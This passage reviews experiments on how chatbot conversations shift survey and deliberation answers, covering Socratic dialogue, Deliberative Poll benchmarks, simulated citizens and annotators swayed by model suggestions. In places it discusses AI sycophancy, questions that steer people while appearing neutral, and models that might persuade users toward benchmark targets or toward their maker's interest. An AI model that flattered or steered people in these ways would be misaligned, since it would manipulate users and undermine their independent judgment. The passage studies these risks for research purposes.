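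Their definition of sycophancy mostly concerns the model's manner. A model can praise someone's insight and still introduce facts that count against her view, so nearly every undirected conversation could be sycophantic while opinions still moved toward feminism. The model therefore did not simply confirm everyone's first answer, though it may have confirmed the answers of people who already favoured feminism, since they moved less.

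A separate measure of confidence would help to show changes that the answers alone miss. In Havin and Kleinman's *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), Israelis discussed policy questions on Telegram with a chatbot or another person, or read paragraphs written by a chatbot or a person. The chatbot was assigned opinions at random and instructed to be assertive, so these were directed conversations. People became more confident in their answers after talking with it. Across the whole experiment, confidence rose about as much among people who kept their answers as among those who changed them. Some of the rise may have come from answering twice, because there was no control group without a conversation or text.

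Participants' impressions are a poor check on either kind of influence. In the feminism experiment, 63% of those who spoke with the model said it supported their view, although nearly two thirds of them had spoken with a version assigned a fixed position. Participants also found the two versions with assigned positions about equally persuasive, even though one changed answers more than twice as much as the other.

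A better check would be to randomly assign respondents to an undirected model that affirms what they say or to one that tests their reasons, and to measure their answers and confidence before and after the conversation. If people kept their answers about equally often in both groups but became more confident only with the affirming model, the extra confidence would come from flattery.

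## Dialogues in which the model mainly asks questions

A model that only asks questions should influence an answer less than one that discusses the issue, because the respondent supplies the facts and reasons herself. Lara designed his Socratic assistant around this idea. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues make a similar claim in *DELIBERATION.IO* for their open-source platform for public deliberation, where a model can question participants about their opinions. They designed its chatbots to facilitate conversations and let participants choose the direction.

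Testing the claim first requires knowing how questioning affects people's answers when no model is involved. If people keep their answers when a human interviewer questions them but change them when a model does, the model has probably done more than give them a chance to think.

### Questions from a human interviewer

In 1958, the philosopher Benson Mates criticised colleagues who relied on people's first reactions to find out what a word means. He proposed a "Socratic questionnaire", in which an interviewer would press people with borderline cases and counterexamples to see whether they kept their off-hand answers. In *Socratic Questionnaires*, Hansen, Francis and Greening (2024) tried a gentle version in three experiments.

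A research assistant chatted by text with one participant at a time, following a script. Participants first judged several short scenarios. The assistant then asked them to explain their judgments, told them that some people see the cases differently, and asked how they would respond. Other people answered the same questions in an ordinary online survey.

In the moral pair of scenarios, a nuclear plant is about to melt down, and the participant can save the nearby town only by taking an action that kills one employee. In one version the death is a side effect, and in the other the participant has to push a foreman into the cooling circuits. A second pair was about whether white plaster walls painted brown count as "brown". A third was about how long a game show contestant must think before she knows the capital of Tanzania, when either $1 or $1 million is at stake.

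In the first experiment, Hansen and colleagues compared 40 conversations with 41 surveys. They found no difference on the nuclear scenarios and signs of a difference on the colour and game show questions. In the second, they found a difference only on the game show question, where people in conversation thought the contestant needed longer. In both experiments, people had signed up specifically for a conversation or for a survey. The first experiment paid $9 for a conversation of about 48 minutes and $2 for a survey of about nine, so the two offers may have attracted different people. In the third, the researchers gave everyone the same description and the same $6, and the difference disappeared. They also found no difference when they pooled the colour and game show answers from all three experiments.

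Hansen and colleagues' participants revised only about 30 of roughly 630 answers under questioning, or 5%, by the coders' count. In the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, people changed their answers to identical questions at least that often without anyone questioning them. However, Hansen and colleagues' participants had given their first answers only minutes earlier, and some may have wanted to seem consistent.

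The result agrees with earlier experiments by Kneer and colleagues, who tried four ways to make people more reflective about philosophical cases and found that none changed people's answers. They delayed the answers, paid for correct ones, asked for reasons or gave people a test that encourages analytical thinking.

This human baseline has limits. Even the pooled analysis, with about 140 people in each group, could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, which is more than twice the effect of the undirected conversations about feminism. The nuclear scenarios, the only moral ones, appeared in just one experiment. The assistant also questioned people mildly, mentioning that others disagreed but offering no counterexample.

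If a model-led dialogue does shift answers, the human result makes it harder to attribute the shift to questioning alone. The model may have introduced something new, such as an alternative the person had not considered. But a larger sample, sharper questions or a topic on which opinions are less settled could also explain the shift.

The conversations were more useful for showing what people thought they had been asked. In the first experiment, 17 of the 40 participants who had conversations had misunderstood a scenario or added something to it. One said they had imagined the foreman as a bad person, which made him easier to sacrifice. Another had answered that the contestant needed zero seconds because he thought the question was about the time the show allowed her. He changed his answer to about 60 seconds when the assistant asked him to explain.

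A survey on euthanasia could benefit in the same way. If a respondent answers 3 because she thinks the word includes switching off life support, a question about what she had in mind would expose the mistake.

### Socratic dialogue about guns and abortion

Model-led questioning has changed answers on political issues. In *Beyond argumentation* (2025), Enríquez, a researcher at Stanford University, reports two preregistered experiments on the deliberation.io platform with 5,000 participants in total. The first concerned gun restrictions based on mental health and compared four activities:

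- a Socratic dialogue, in which a model prompted people to spell out the arguments for their position
- reflective writing, without a model
- help from a model in regulating their emotions
- grammar correction by a model

People who started with extreme positions moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after the other activities. The comparison with reflective writing is the most informative because both activities prompt reflection. The dialogue's larger effect must therefore come from something other than reflection in general, such as the model's questions or the greater effort people make when something replies.

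The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with a single control, grammar correction, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. Participants with extreme positions again moderated them, most of all on abortion. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so politeness toward the researchers is a less likely explanation. But because the experiment had no reflective-writing group, these effects may have come from thinking about the issue for longer rather than from the model's influence.

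Some effects lasted at least a month, and others did not. Opinions on issues that the dialogue had not covered changed very little, so in a survey about several issues, a dialogue about one need not distort answers about the others. This also suggests that people did not become more moderate in general, or learn a way of reasoning that they applied to other issues.

Participants felt equally in control of their opinions in every condition. The Socratic model therefore didn't feel more intrusive than a grammar checker, which matters for whether respondents would accept it. But their feeling of control is weak evidence that their answers were independent of the model, since participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiment underestimated how much a chatbot's advice had affected them.

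Braley and colleagues appear to have registered the first experiment as *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025), with the stated aim of improving the quality of people's arguments. But in the transcripts, Enríquez found that moderation was associated with considering alternative perspectives, not with better arguments.

That finding fits reflective judgment, which requires considering alternatives but not arguing well. But it is only a correlation, because Enríquez did not randomly assign people to consider alternatives. People already willing to moderate their views may have been more willing to discuss the other side. It also matters who raised the alternatives. A participant may have thought of them herself when the model asked for her reasons, but if they first appeared in the model's questions, the dialogue was partly a briefing. Researchers could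 check this by marking where each consideration first appears in the transcript.

### Whether moderation is a sign of reflection

In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that participants in human discussion forums become more moderate because they meet other perspectives and have to justify their own, not because others press them to conform. For example, someone who has heard only one side of an argument may choose an answer at one end of a scale, then move toward the middle once she sees what worries the other side.

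But people can also reach extreme positions through reflection. A Jordanian who has thought about euthanasia for years and answers 1 would not have a more considered view if she moved to 3. On some questions, such as whether slavery is justifiable, nearly everyone would expect reflection to lead to an answer at the end of the scale. A researcher who treats moderation as proof of reflection is assuming that moderate answers are more considered.

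The pattern of who changed is consistent with both reflection and persuasion. In Enríquez's experiments, the effects were concentrated among people who were unsure of their positions, were easily influenced by political leaders and had little contact with the other party. These people may have had the most to gain from reflection, because they had rarely needed to consider the other side, but they may also have been the easiest to influence. The effect was largest for abortion, the topic on which the parties agreed most at the start. This suggests that some people discovered common ground, but it could equally mean that opinions move more easily when the other side's position is close.

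*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) found that explaining their reasons to a neutral AI interviewer made people's views less moderate. This is evidence against the idea that explaining one's reasons normally leads to moderation. The study randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to different combinations of survey questions and AI interviews about tariffs and a path to legal status for undocumented immigrants. The AI could ask up to three follow-up questions on each topic. Its instructions were to find out why people held their views and how open they were to counterarguments, without leading them or putting words in their mouths.

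In one group in Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), people chose an answer on a seven-point scale, explained it to the AI, completed questions about themselves and then answered again. Their second answers were slightly further from the neutral midpoint, by 0.064 for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs. If these are steps on the seven-point scale, each is about one point or less on a 100-point scale. That is too small to matter for most surveys, but it shows that people can also become more extreme when a model asks for their reasons.

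Austin and colleagues had anticipated one reason the interview might make people more extreme. People who have already committed to an answer may look for reasons to defend it, so explaining it makes them surer. Another group avoided this early commitment by giving ratings only after the interview. But because both of its ratings came after the interview, the change between them could not show whether the interview had made people more extreme.

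The Stanford and Ohio experiments are compatible. Enríquez found the effect among people who started with extreme positions, while Austin and colleagues averaged over everyone, including people near the middle who had more room to move outward. The kind of question may also matter, since asking "Why do you think so?" tends to make people defend their view, while bringing up an alternative encourages them to compare the two.

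*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment with 527 Americans that varied the side people argued, the mode of dialogue and whether they had a financial incentive. Here too, the effects on attitudes toward political opponents depended on the design, and AI dialogues overall did no better than activities without AI. Survey designers therefore can't treat "Socratic dialogue" as a single treatment with a known effect.

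### Questioning a label that has a correct answer

It is easier to tell whether questioning improved an answer when the correct answer is known. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) tested a Socratic model on data annotation, which means labelling examples that developers use to train AI. Each of 133 participants labelled two items. One was an Amazon review that might be sarcastic, for which there is no agreed answer. The other was a sentence that might state where somebody lived or died, for which official guidelines usually give an answer.

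One such sentence was that Litvinenko died of radioactive poisoning "in his home in London". Participants had to decide whether the sentence expresses the relation "Litvinenko lived in London". After choosing a label, they discussed it with Claude 3 Haiku, which had these instructions:

1. Start from the participant's claim about the label.
2. Ask clarifying questions or point to possible gaps in the reasoning.
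3. If the reasoning is inconsistent, ask for a revised claim and begin again.
4. If it is sound, encourage the participant to confirm the label and move on.

The model had to keep its replies to two or three sentences and avoid outside knowledge. Participants could change the label after replying at least twice. Khadar and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier study by Schaekermann and colleagues, in which annotators discussed the same items with each other.

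| | Socratic model | Earlier study with human discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed, sarcasm | 6.15% | 11.44% |
| Labels changed, lived or died | 23.85% | 7.63% |
| Final accuracy, lived or died | 64.79% | 48.86% |
| Confidence after discussion | 28% of participants more confident | No change |

The difference was statistically significant for the other task but not for sarcasm. Khadar and colleagues also report that people became more accurate when they changed their answers after talking to the model. These revisions can be checked, unlike the shifts on abortion or guns, so this is the best available evidence that a model's questions can improve judgments.

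The comparison with human discussion is less secure. The 64.79% appears to be 46 correct labels out of 71, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the model or to human discussion, and the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. Annotators in the earlier study also did not discuss some labels because they already mostly agreed, which would lower the share that changed.

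Of the 31 labels that people switched on the second task, 24 went from "expressed" to "not expressed". This makes sense if the model kept asking whether the sentence really states the relation, because such questions put more pressure on people who think it does than on people who think it doesn't. Here the pressure improved accuracy. On a values question, similar questioning could move most people in one direction, and there would be no answer key to check whether that direction was right.

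The model's own judgment may also have influenced its questions. Khadar and colleagues told it not to use outside knowledge, but it could still work out a label from the sentence and question people harder if they chose a different one. To test this, researchers could record the label the model would choose and check whether people also move toward it on items where it is wrong. If they do, the model's questions would be steering them much as a suggested label might.

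The increase in confidence is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Confidence should rise when people find the correct label, but there was no agreed answer for sarcasm. Some people may have felt surer simply because the model questioned their reasoning and then accepted it.

### How questions steer

Questions can carry assumptions without stating a view. A model might ask the woman who answered 3 on euthanasia, "What would stop a family from pushing an old woman into it?" It could also ask, "What would you tell a dying man who has wanted this for years?" The first question assumes that families may exert pressure, and the second assumes a settled wish to die. She has to either accept the assumption or challenge it. A fact-checker like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used would probably miss these assumptions, because a question makes no claim it could rate as true or false.

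Questions that repeat the respondent's own words can still influence her. If she has mentioned pressure on old people, asking how that pressure would arise adds no new assumption. But it tests only that reason, and she may give it up if she can't explain how the pressure would arise. A model that questioned one side's reasons this closely but not the other's would be arguing for a side, even if every question were fair.

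The model also chooses which topic to pursue. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of follow-up question that interviewers use. Their examples respond to an imagined participant who believes that technology "can do a lot of good, but it can also be stressful". All four are about the stress rather than the good. They ask her to describe what she was doing when she felt stressed, give a recent example, explain what she means by stressful, or say why she thinks technology is stressful.

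This was reasonable for Jacobsen and colleagues, who were studying stress caused by technology. But if a survey then asked whether technology does more good than harm, the participant would have just spent several minutes recalling the harm. Austin and colleagues cite an influential political science theory that people answer survey questions from whatever considerations are easiest to recall at that moment. On that theory, even her own memories could shift her answer if the model's questions determined which ones she recalled.

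Removing expert information from a model's questions would not obviously make people reflect more. In *Thinking Assistants* (2023), Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni had 80 people think for at least five minutes about whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. They randomly assigned each person to write a diary entry or use one of three chatbots, which asked questions, gave advice, or combined questions with expert information. Raters who did not know which condition each text came from found the most reflective thinking in the combined condition.

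The experiment had only 20 people in each group, so it could detect only fairly large differences. It measured how reflective people's writing looked, not whether their decisions improved. Still, the result suggests a conflict for survey designers. Good questions draw on knowledge of the subject, but the more knowledge a model puts into its questions, the less of the content comes from the respondent alone.

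A model can also steer respondents by signalling when an answer is good enough. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a warning that the encouraging remarks interviewers use to keep people talking can show approval or disapproval. Khadar and colleagues designed their system to give such a signal. The model questioned people until it found their reasoning sound, then encouraged them to confirm their label, and the researchers list this validation among its useful roles. Whether someone's reasoning about euthanasia is sound is partly a moral judgment. Suppose the model accepts an appeal to personal autonomy after one question but asks four about an appeal to the sanctity of life. Respondents who appeal to the sanctity of life would have to work harder to keep their answer, and some would learn that changing it ends the questioning.

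Giving everyone the same number of questions would remove that signal, though the model's wording could still convey approval. Neutral acknowledgements, which Jacobsen and colleagues instructed their chatbot to use, would help prevent this. Researchers could also ask other people to read the questions without the respondent's replies and guess which answer the model favored. If they guessed correctly more often than chance, the questions would have revealed the model's leaning.

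A stricter option is to write the questions in advance. In Hansen and colleagues' third experiment, one group took a survey that chose prewritten requests for an explanation based on each person's answers. This group's judgments did not differ measurably from those of people who chatted with the assistant or took the ordinary survey. A fixed list lets supporters and opponents of euthanasia inspect every question beforehand, and it gives everyone with the same first answer the same follow-up. But it cannot respond to a misunderstanding that nobody anticipated. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting the model write its own questions only while checking what the respondent thinks "euthanasia" means, then switching to the fixed list when the conversation turns to whether euthanasia is justifiable.

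## Chatbot conversations compared with Deliberative Polls

A survey question about euthanasia has no agreed correct answer, so inspecting the questions a model asks cannot show whether respondents reached the answers they would have given after reflection. Deliberative Polls offer a possible outside standard because they record how answers change after people have had time, balanced information and a chance to argue with each other, without a language model. If conversations with a model change answers in a similar way, that is some reason to think the conversations helped people reflect.

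### How a Deliberative Poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers have since run more than 150 of these polls in 50 countries, according to Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* A poll usually goes as follows:

1. Organisers poll a random sample of the population. For America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 registered voters, they sampled home addresses, as Wali and Tayyab (2026) describe in *Before You Poll with LLMs*.
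2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree.
4. They put questions to a panel of experts with competing views.
5. They answer the original poll again.

On Stanford University's online platform, each group has about 5 to 12 people. Software manages the queue of speakers, who get up to 45 seconds each, and the group votes on when to move to the next proposal.

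Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about taxes can still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. Nobody has to decide in advance which answer is better. Participants learn facts and hear what worries their opponents. Hewitt and colleagues say that participants who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse.

Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that that last claim is an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls. Reassuringly, groups did not routinely converge, move toward the nearer extreme or adopt the views of their socially advantaged members.

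But people may still go along with the prevailing opinion in their group. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups at American colleges and universities, from 0 (opposes the proposal) to 2 (supports it). Where average support in the discussion was one point higher, the group's opinions moved 1.6 points further toward support on a scale from 0 to 10. Even participants who had not spoken about the proposal moved 1.2 points further. The relationship was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced new ideas. This is only a correlation, and participants could have been persuaded by good reasons or simply gone along with the group.

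### Comparing the changes proposal by proposal

To build DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four polls and used the results for American participants.

| Poll | Participants | Topics | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes, benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Fossil fuel emissions, alternative energy | 12 |
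| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked choice voting, rules for casting a vote | 8 |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | Six topics about chatbots | 36 |

They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one of the 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. The discussions were undirected; they told the model only to keep its name and maker secret, and an editable opening message asked it to be a discussion partner. Discussions lasted ten minutes on average. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking with the model.

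About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the policy proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include the random changes people make when they answer the same question twice.

For the comparison with the polls, Hewitt and colleagues instead calculated the net change on each proposal, in which increases and decreases cancel out. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the conversations, both for the policy proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). This association also held within groups of participants defined by party or by their first answers. The travel group showed no detectable association for either the policy proposals (p = 0.46) or the chatbot proposals (p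 = 0.26).

Hewitt and colleagues show the correlations in charts but do not print their values. If they used an ordinary correlation test and treated every proposal as independent, the p-values would correspond to correlations of about 0.43 for policy and 0.42 for chatbots. The polls would then account for a little under a fifth of the variation in the chatbot results. These estimates are rough at best. Random error in both sets of averages weakens the observed correlation, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, so the true one is probably higher. The proposals are also not all independent, since three concern ranked choice voting, in local, state and congressional elections. In a test that allowed for this, the same p-value would generally correspond to a higher correlation.

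A correlation also omits some information a survey designer would want. The table shows invented average changes for four of the proposals.

| Proposal | Poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealth of the richest | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Encourage new nuclear plants | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Require photo ID to vote | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Give every adult $1,000 a month | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

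Both chatbots have a correlation of 0.98 with the poll, but chatbot A mostly moves people much less than the poll did, and chatbot B moves them the opposite way on two of the four proposals. Hewitt and colleagues describe the models' influence as "directionally aligned" with deliberation, but a positive correlation does not establish that. It would help to know for how many proposals the poll and the conversations moved answers in the same direction.

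The null result in the travel group is weaker evidence than it looks because that group was only a third as large as the discussion group, which made its averages noisier and any association harder to detect. Hewitt and colleagues report no direct test of whether the associations in the two groups differed. They also conclude that the changes did not come from people thinking about the issue independently, but comparison with a control group that talked about travel cannot establish that.

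### Spread and the gap between parties

The standard deviation of people's answers rose by 0.11 points after conversations about policy and by 0.10 after conversations about chatbots, whereas in the polls it fell by 0.13. The rise after the conversations was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it.

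The fall in the polls also needs to be compared with a control group. In the Meta forums of 2022 and 2023, organisers randomly assigned some people to deliberate and others only to answer the survey twice. Goyal and colleagues compared the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation.

| Meta forum | Median change in variance, deliberation | Median change in variance, survey only | Questions on which variance rose, deliberation | Questions on which variance rose, survey only |
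|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (32 countries) | −4.0% | −6.8% | 39% | 3% |
| 2023 (4 countries) | −9.3% | −5.8% | 9% | 2% |

Answers became more similar even among people who had not deliberated, and in 2022 they did so more than among those who had. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 papers, about half of which found that deliberation increases polarization and half that it reduces it. A smaller spread is therefore not a reliable sign of deliberation, and the slightly larger spread after the chatbot conversations is weak evidence against them.

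The average difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Answering twice is less likely to explain this result, because random changes in individual answers mostly cancel out in a party's average. However, Hewitt and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and their comparison has no control group for the polls.

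They suggest that the chatbots' sycophancy may be responsible, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that chatbot conversations lack the contact between Democrats and Republicans that a Deliberative Poll provides.

The task people do with the model may also matter. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, participants who argued for their own side with an AI partner moved further toward the opposing position than people doing a similar task without AI (*d* = 0.43). When participants had to argue against their own side, the AI made no measurable difference. DeliberationBench used open-ended chats, and another design might have narrowed the party gap.

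Deliberative Polls suggest that Americans would be less divided by party if they thought more about these proposals, while chatbot conversations suggest that they would be about as divided as before. A researcher who wanted to describe reflective public opinion would have to decide which of these to believe, even if both methods gave the same national average.

### Six models with similar effects

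Hewitt and colleagues describe the six models' effects as strikingly similar. For each topic, they ran a single test of whether the models differed in how they changed answers across all its proposals. The models differed significantly only on emissions targets (p = 0.01). Even if the models had identical effects, 12 such tests would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one result that extreme.

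The experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between models, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which fits the reported averages, a direct comparison of two models on one proposal would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 points or more. The average person's answer moved by about that much in total.

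If the effects really are similar, the models may have given people much the same good information. All six learned from large, probably overlapping collections of text, and any competent model asked about a wealth tax would mention how much money the tax might raise and how rich people might avoid it. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities, yet the two had similar effects. The models' manner may therefore have mattered less than the information they had in common.

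But that content could include a shared lean, like the Democratic one that Aldahoul and colleagues found. People in the polls changed their answers without talking to a model, so the association with the polls counts somewhat against this explanation but does not rule it out. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and those experts may draw on the same kinds of sources that shaped the models. A model and a briefing could then agree because both left out the same arguments.

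Some of the proposals could help show whether a shared liberal lean or shared information is the better explanation. A shared liberal lean should lower support for cutting the corporate tax rate or requiring photo ID, however support changed in the polls. If support for such proposals rose after both the polls and the conversations, shared information would be the better explanation. With only a few such proposals, the test would be suggestive but not conclusive.

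### From similar averages to similar reflection

Two groups can have the same average change for different reasons. Suppose support for a wealth tax rises by half a point in both a Deliberative Poll and a chatbot experiment. In the poll, opponents may have learned how the tax would work and softened their views. In the chatbot experiment, supporters may have heard more reasons to agree and become more enthusiastic. The association within groups of people sorted by their first answers makes a contrast this complete unlikely, but a milder one would fit the unchanged party gap.

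Goyal and colleagues measure changes that an average can hide. For every pair of participants, they check whether the one who was more supportive before is still more supportive afterwards. Kendall's *τ* is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. If everyone moves up by one point, *τ* is 1. In the 2023 forum, the median *τ* was 0.385 for people who only answered twice and 0.327 for those who deliberated, so about 31% of pairs reversed without deliberation and 34% with it. The difference is small, but it appeared on 93% of the questions.

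Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their positions, though careless answers would reorder people too. Hewitt and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could calculate *τ* for the discussion and travel groups. If the discussions reordered people no more than the travel chats did, the discussions would resemble the polls mostly in their average results.

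The chatbot proposals raise a separate problem, because they make up more than half of the benchmark and the models were discussing products like themselves. The models' developers have a commercial interest in the answers. The proposals include making chatbots as humanlike as possible even if users do not know this, and having them use past conversations to improve the user's experience. The travel chats control for the experience of using a chatbot, but not for its statements about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues recommend particular concern when a model moves people away from the poll result in a direction that benefits its maker. They also tested the policy proposals separately, so the association for those proposals does not depend on the chatbot questions.

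The polls are also several years old. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They kept the 2023 questions about chatbots, although they acknowledge that AI changes especially fast. People who discussed humanlike chatbots in 2023 had seen much less of them than people answering after GPT-5's release. A model that gave people accurate, newer information might therefore look worse because it moved them away from the old poll result.

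The models' training data may also include the polls' results. The full data from the 2019 poll are free to download, and Stanford has published reports on other polls. A model trained on results showing that a poll increased support for a proposal might present that proposal more favourably, and the poll would then no longer be an independent standard for comparison.

Work by Wali and Tayyab suggests that models do not simply reproduce the 2019 results. They instructed five models to play the poll's participants, using 13 characteristics such as party, age and income, and to answer before and after a briefing. On five questions about people in the opposing party, the human participants became less hostile by 0.21 points. The participants simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50 points, while those simulated by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became less hostile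 by 1.0 to 1.4 points. DeepSeek V3's barely changed. The comparison is not entirely fair because the humans had deliberated and the models had only read a briefing. A model could also have learned the general direction of a result from its training data but fail to reproduce the result in this task. Using polls completed after the training data ends would avoid this problem.

DeliberationBench also compares only immediate changes. Most of the opinion change in the political persuasion experiments faded within months, and changes after undirected conversations may fade too. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) draws on a deliberation experiment with a one-year follow-up, so researchers could compare how much of the change lasts after deliberation and after chatbot conversations.

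### Uses of the benchmark

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to use their measure as a training target. A model that had memorised the poll results and pushed everyone towards them could score very well, even though it would be persuading people rather than helping them reflect. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a perfect correlation is not the goal, but they treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning sign.

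There are other reasons not to treat the polls as the right answer. A model might give someone a relevant fact that the poll's briefing left out, and so change her view for the better in a way the poll did not. A different random sample might also have changed its mind differently. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that all their data come from the United States, and that the polls rest on an ideal from Western liberal democracy that people in communitarian or Confucian traditions may not share. That would matter for the Jordanian answers on euthanasia, for example.

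The benchmark also cannot show why people changed their answers. Kroner Dale and colleagues say a model could move people in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll by giving faulty arguments or only one side. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model increases belief in true information and represents different viewpoints fairly.

Repeating the experiment for every new model would be expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. The failures Wali and Tayyab found in simulated participants are a serious obstacle to this plan. When they replaced the policy briefing with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, the participants simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini still became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change in the real poll.

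In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with newer models. They built simulated citizens from the records of 498 real respondents to a 2017 Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens reproduced neither the panel's first answers nor its later changes. In the paper's other simulated discussions, many participants changed sides, but for five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same whether or not participants could see what the others had said.

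Kroner Dale and colleagues intend to validate their simulation against experiments with people before relying on it. They would have to repeat this validation for new models, because if the simulation missed a harmful influence, it would not lead to the human experiment needed to find it.

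## Scoring models against answers that models helped to shape

When a briefing changes people's answers, it also changes the standard that researchers use to score models. The trials of model-led reflection already had this problem, because they tested their predictions on labels participants gave after a dialogue. The clearest measurements of circular scoring come from data annotation, where researchers can score a model against labels people chose after seeing its suggestions and against labels people chose without seeing them.

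### Human labels made with a model's suggestions

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for paid studies, and collected more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, participants read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt mentioned. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

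A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked for each excerpt and could ignore them. The first saw a plain list, the second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted among the answer options.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
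| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per annotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions did not make annotators faster. Those who saw them took seconds longer, perhaps because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task than the control group, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. It can't have made much difference to how often they followed the suggestions either, since the overlap was above 80% in all three groups.

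The suggestions also raised GPT-4's measured performance. Schroeder and colleagues measured performance with *F1*, which scores how well two sets of labels match on a scale from 0 to 1. It is twice the number of labels the sets share, divided by the total number of labels in both. Suppose GPT-4 assigns a theme to 20 excerpts, the human majority assigns it to 10, and they agree on 6. F1 is then 12/30, or 0.4. If annotators see GPT-4's suggestions and accept 8 more of them, the human majority assigns the theme to 18 excerpts and agrees with GPT-4 on 14. F1 rises to 28/38, or about 0.74, although GPT-4's labels have not changed.

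In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its plain list. Llama 3.1, tested in the same way with its own suggestions, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score rose most on health education and support, from 0.20 to 0.76, and stayed at 0.81 on discussion of life after the pandemic. The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the conversations, since the control group found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data and the group with the plain list found 19.

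A label suggestion is a more direct influence than a briefing. It shows the annotator the exact answer that researchers will later score, just as she has to choose, and gives no reasons for it. A briefing does something similar only if the model states a verdict, as in the moral advice experiments. Annotators also have little at stake in whether an excerpt mentions health education, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that paid online workers may be especially easy to influence. Someone with a firm view on euthanasia would presumably follow a model less readily, and undirected conversations about policy hardly changed answers. The effect in a survey would therefore probably be much smaller, but it would raise the model's score in the same way.

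### How influence enters a score

Suppose that in a hypothetical survey, 60% of respondents agree with a model when they answer unaided. After a briefing by the same model, a fifth of the other 40% switch to its answer, and nobody switches away. Measured agreement rises to 68%. A developer who achieved that increase by retraining the model would report it as progress, but here the model has not changed.

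The second example uses a scale from 0 to 100. The average unaided answer is 40 and the model's own answer is 70. Reflection by itself would raise people's answers by 5 points. The briefing also pulls them toward the model by 0.3 of the distance between its answer and theirs. Together these give:

aided answer = unaided answer + reflection + pull × (model's answer − unaided answer)

= 40 + 5 + 0.3 × (70 − 40) = 54

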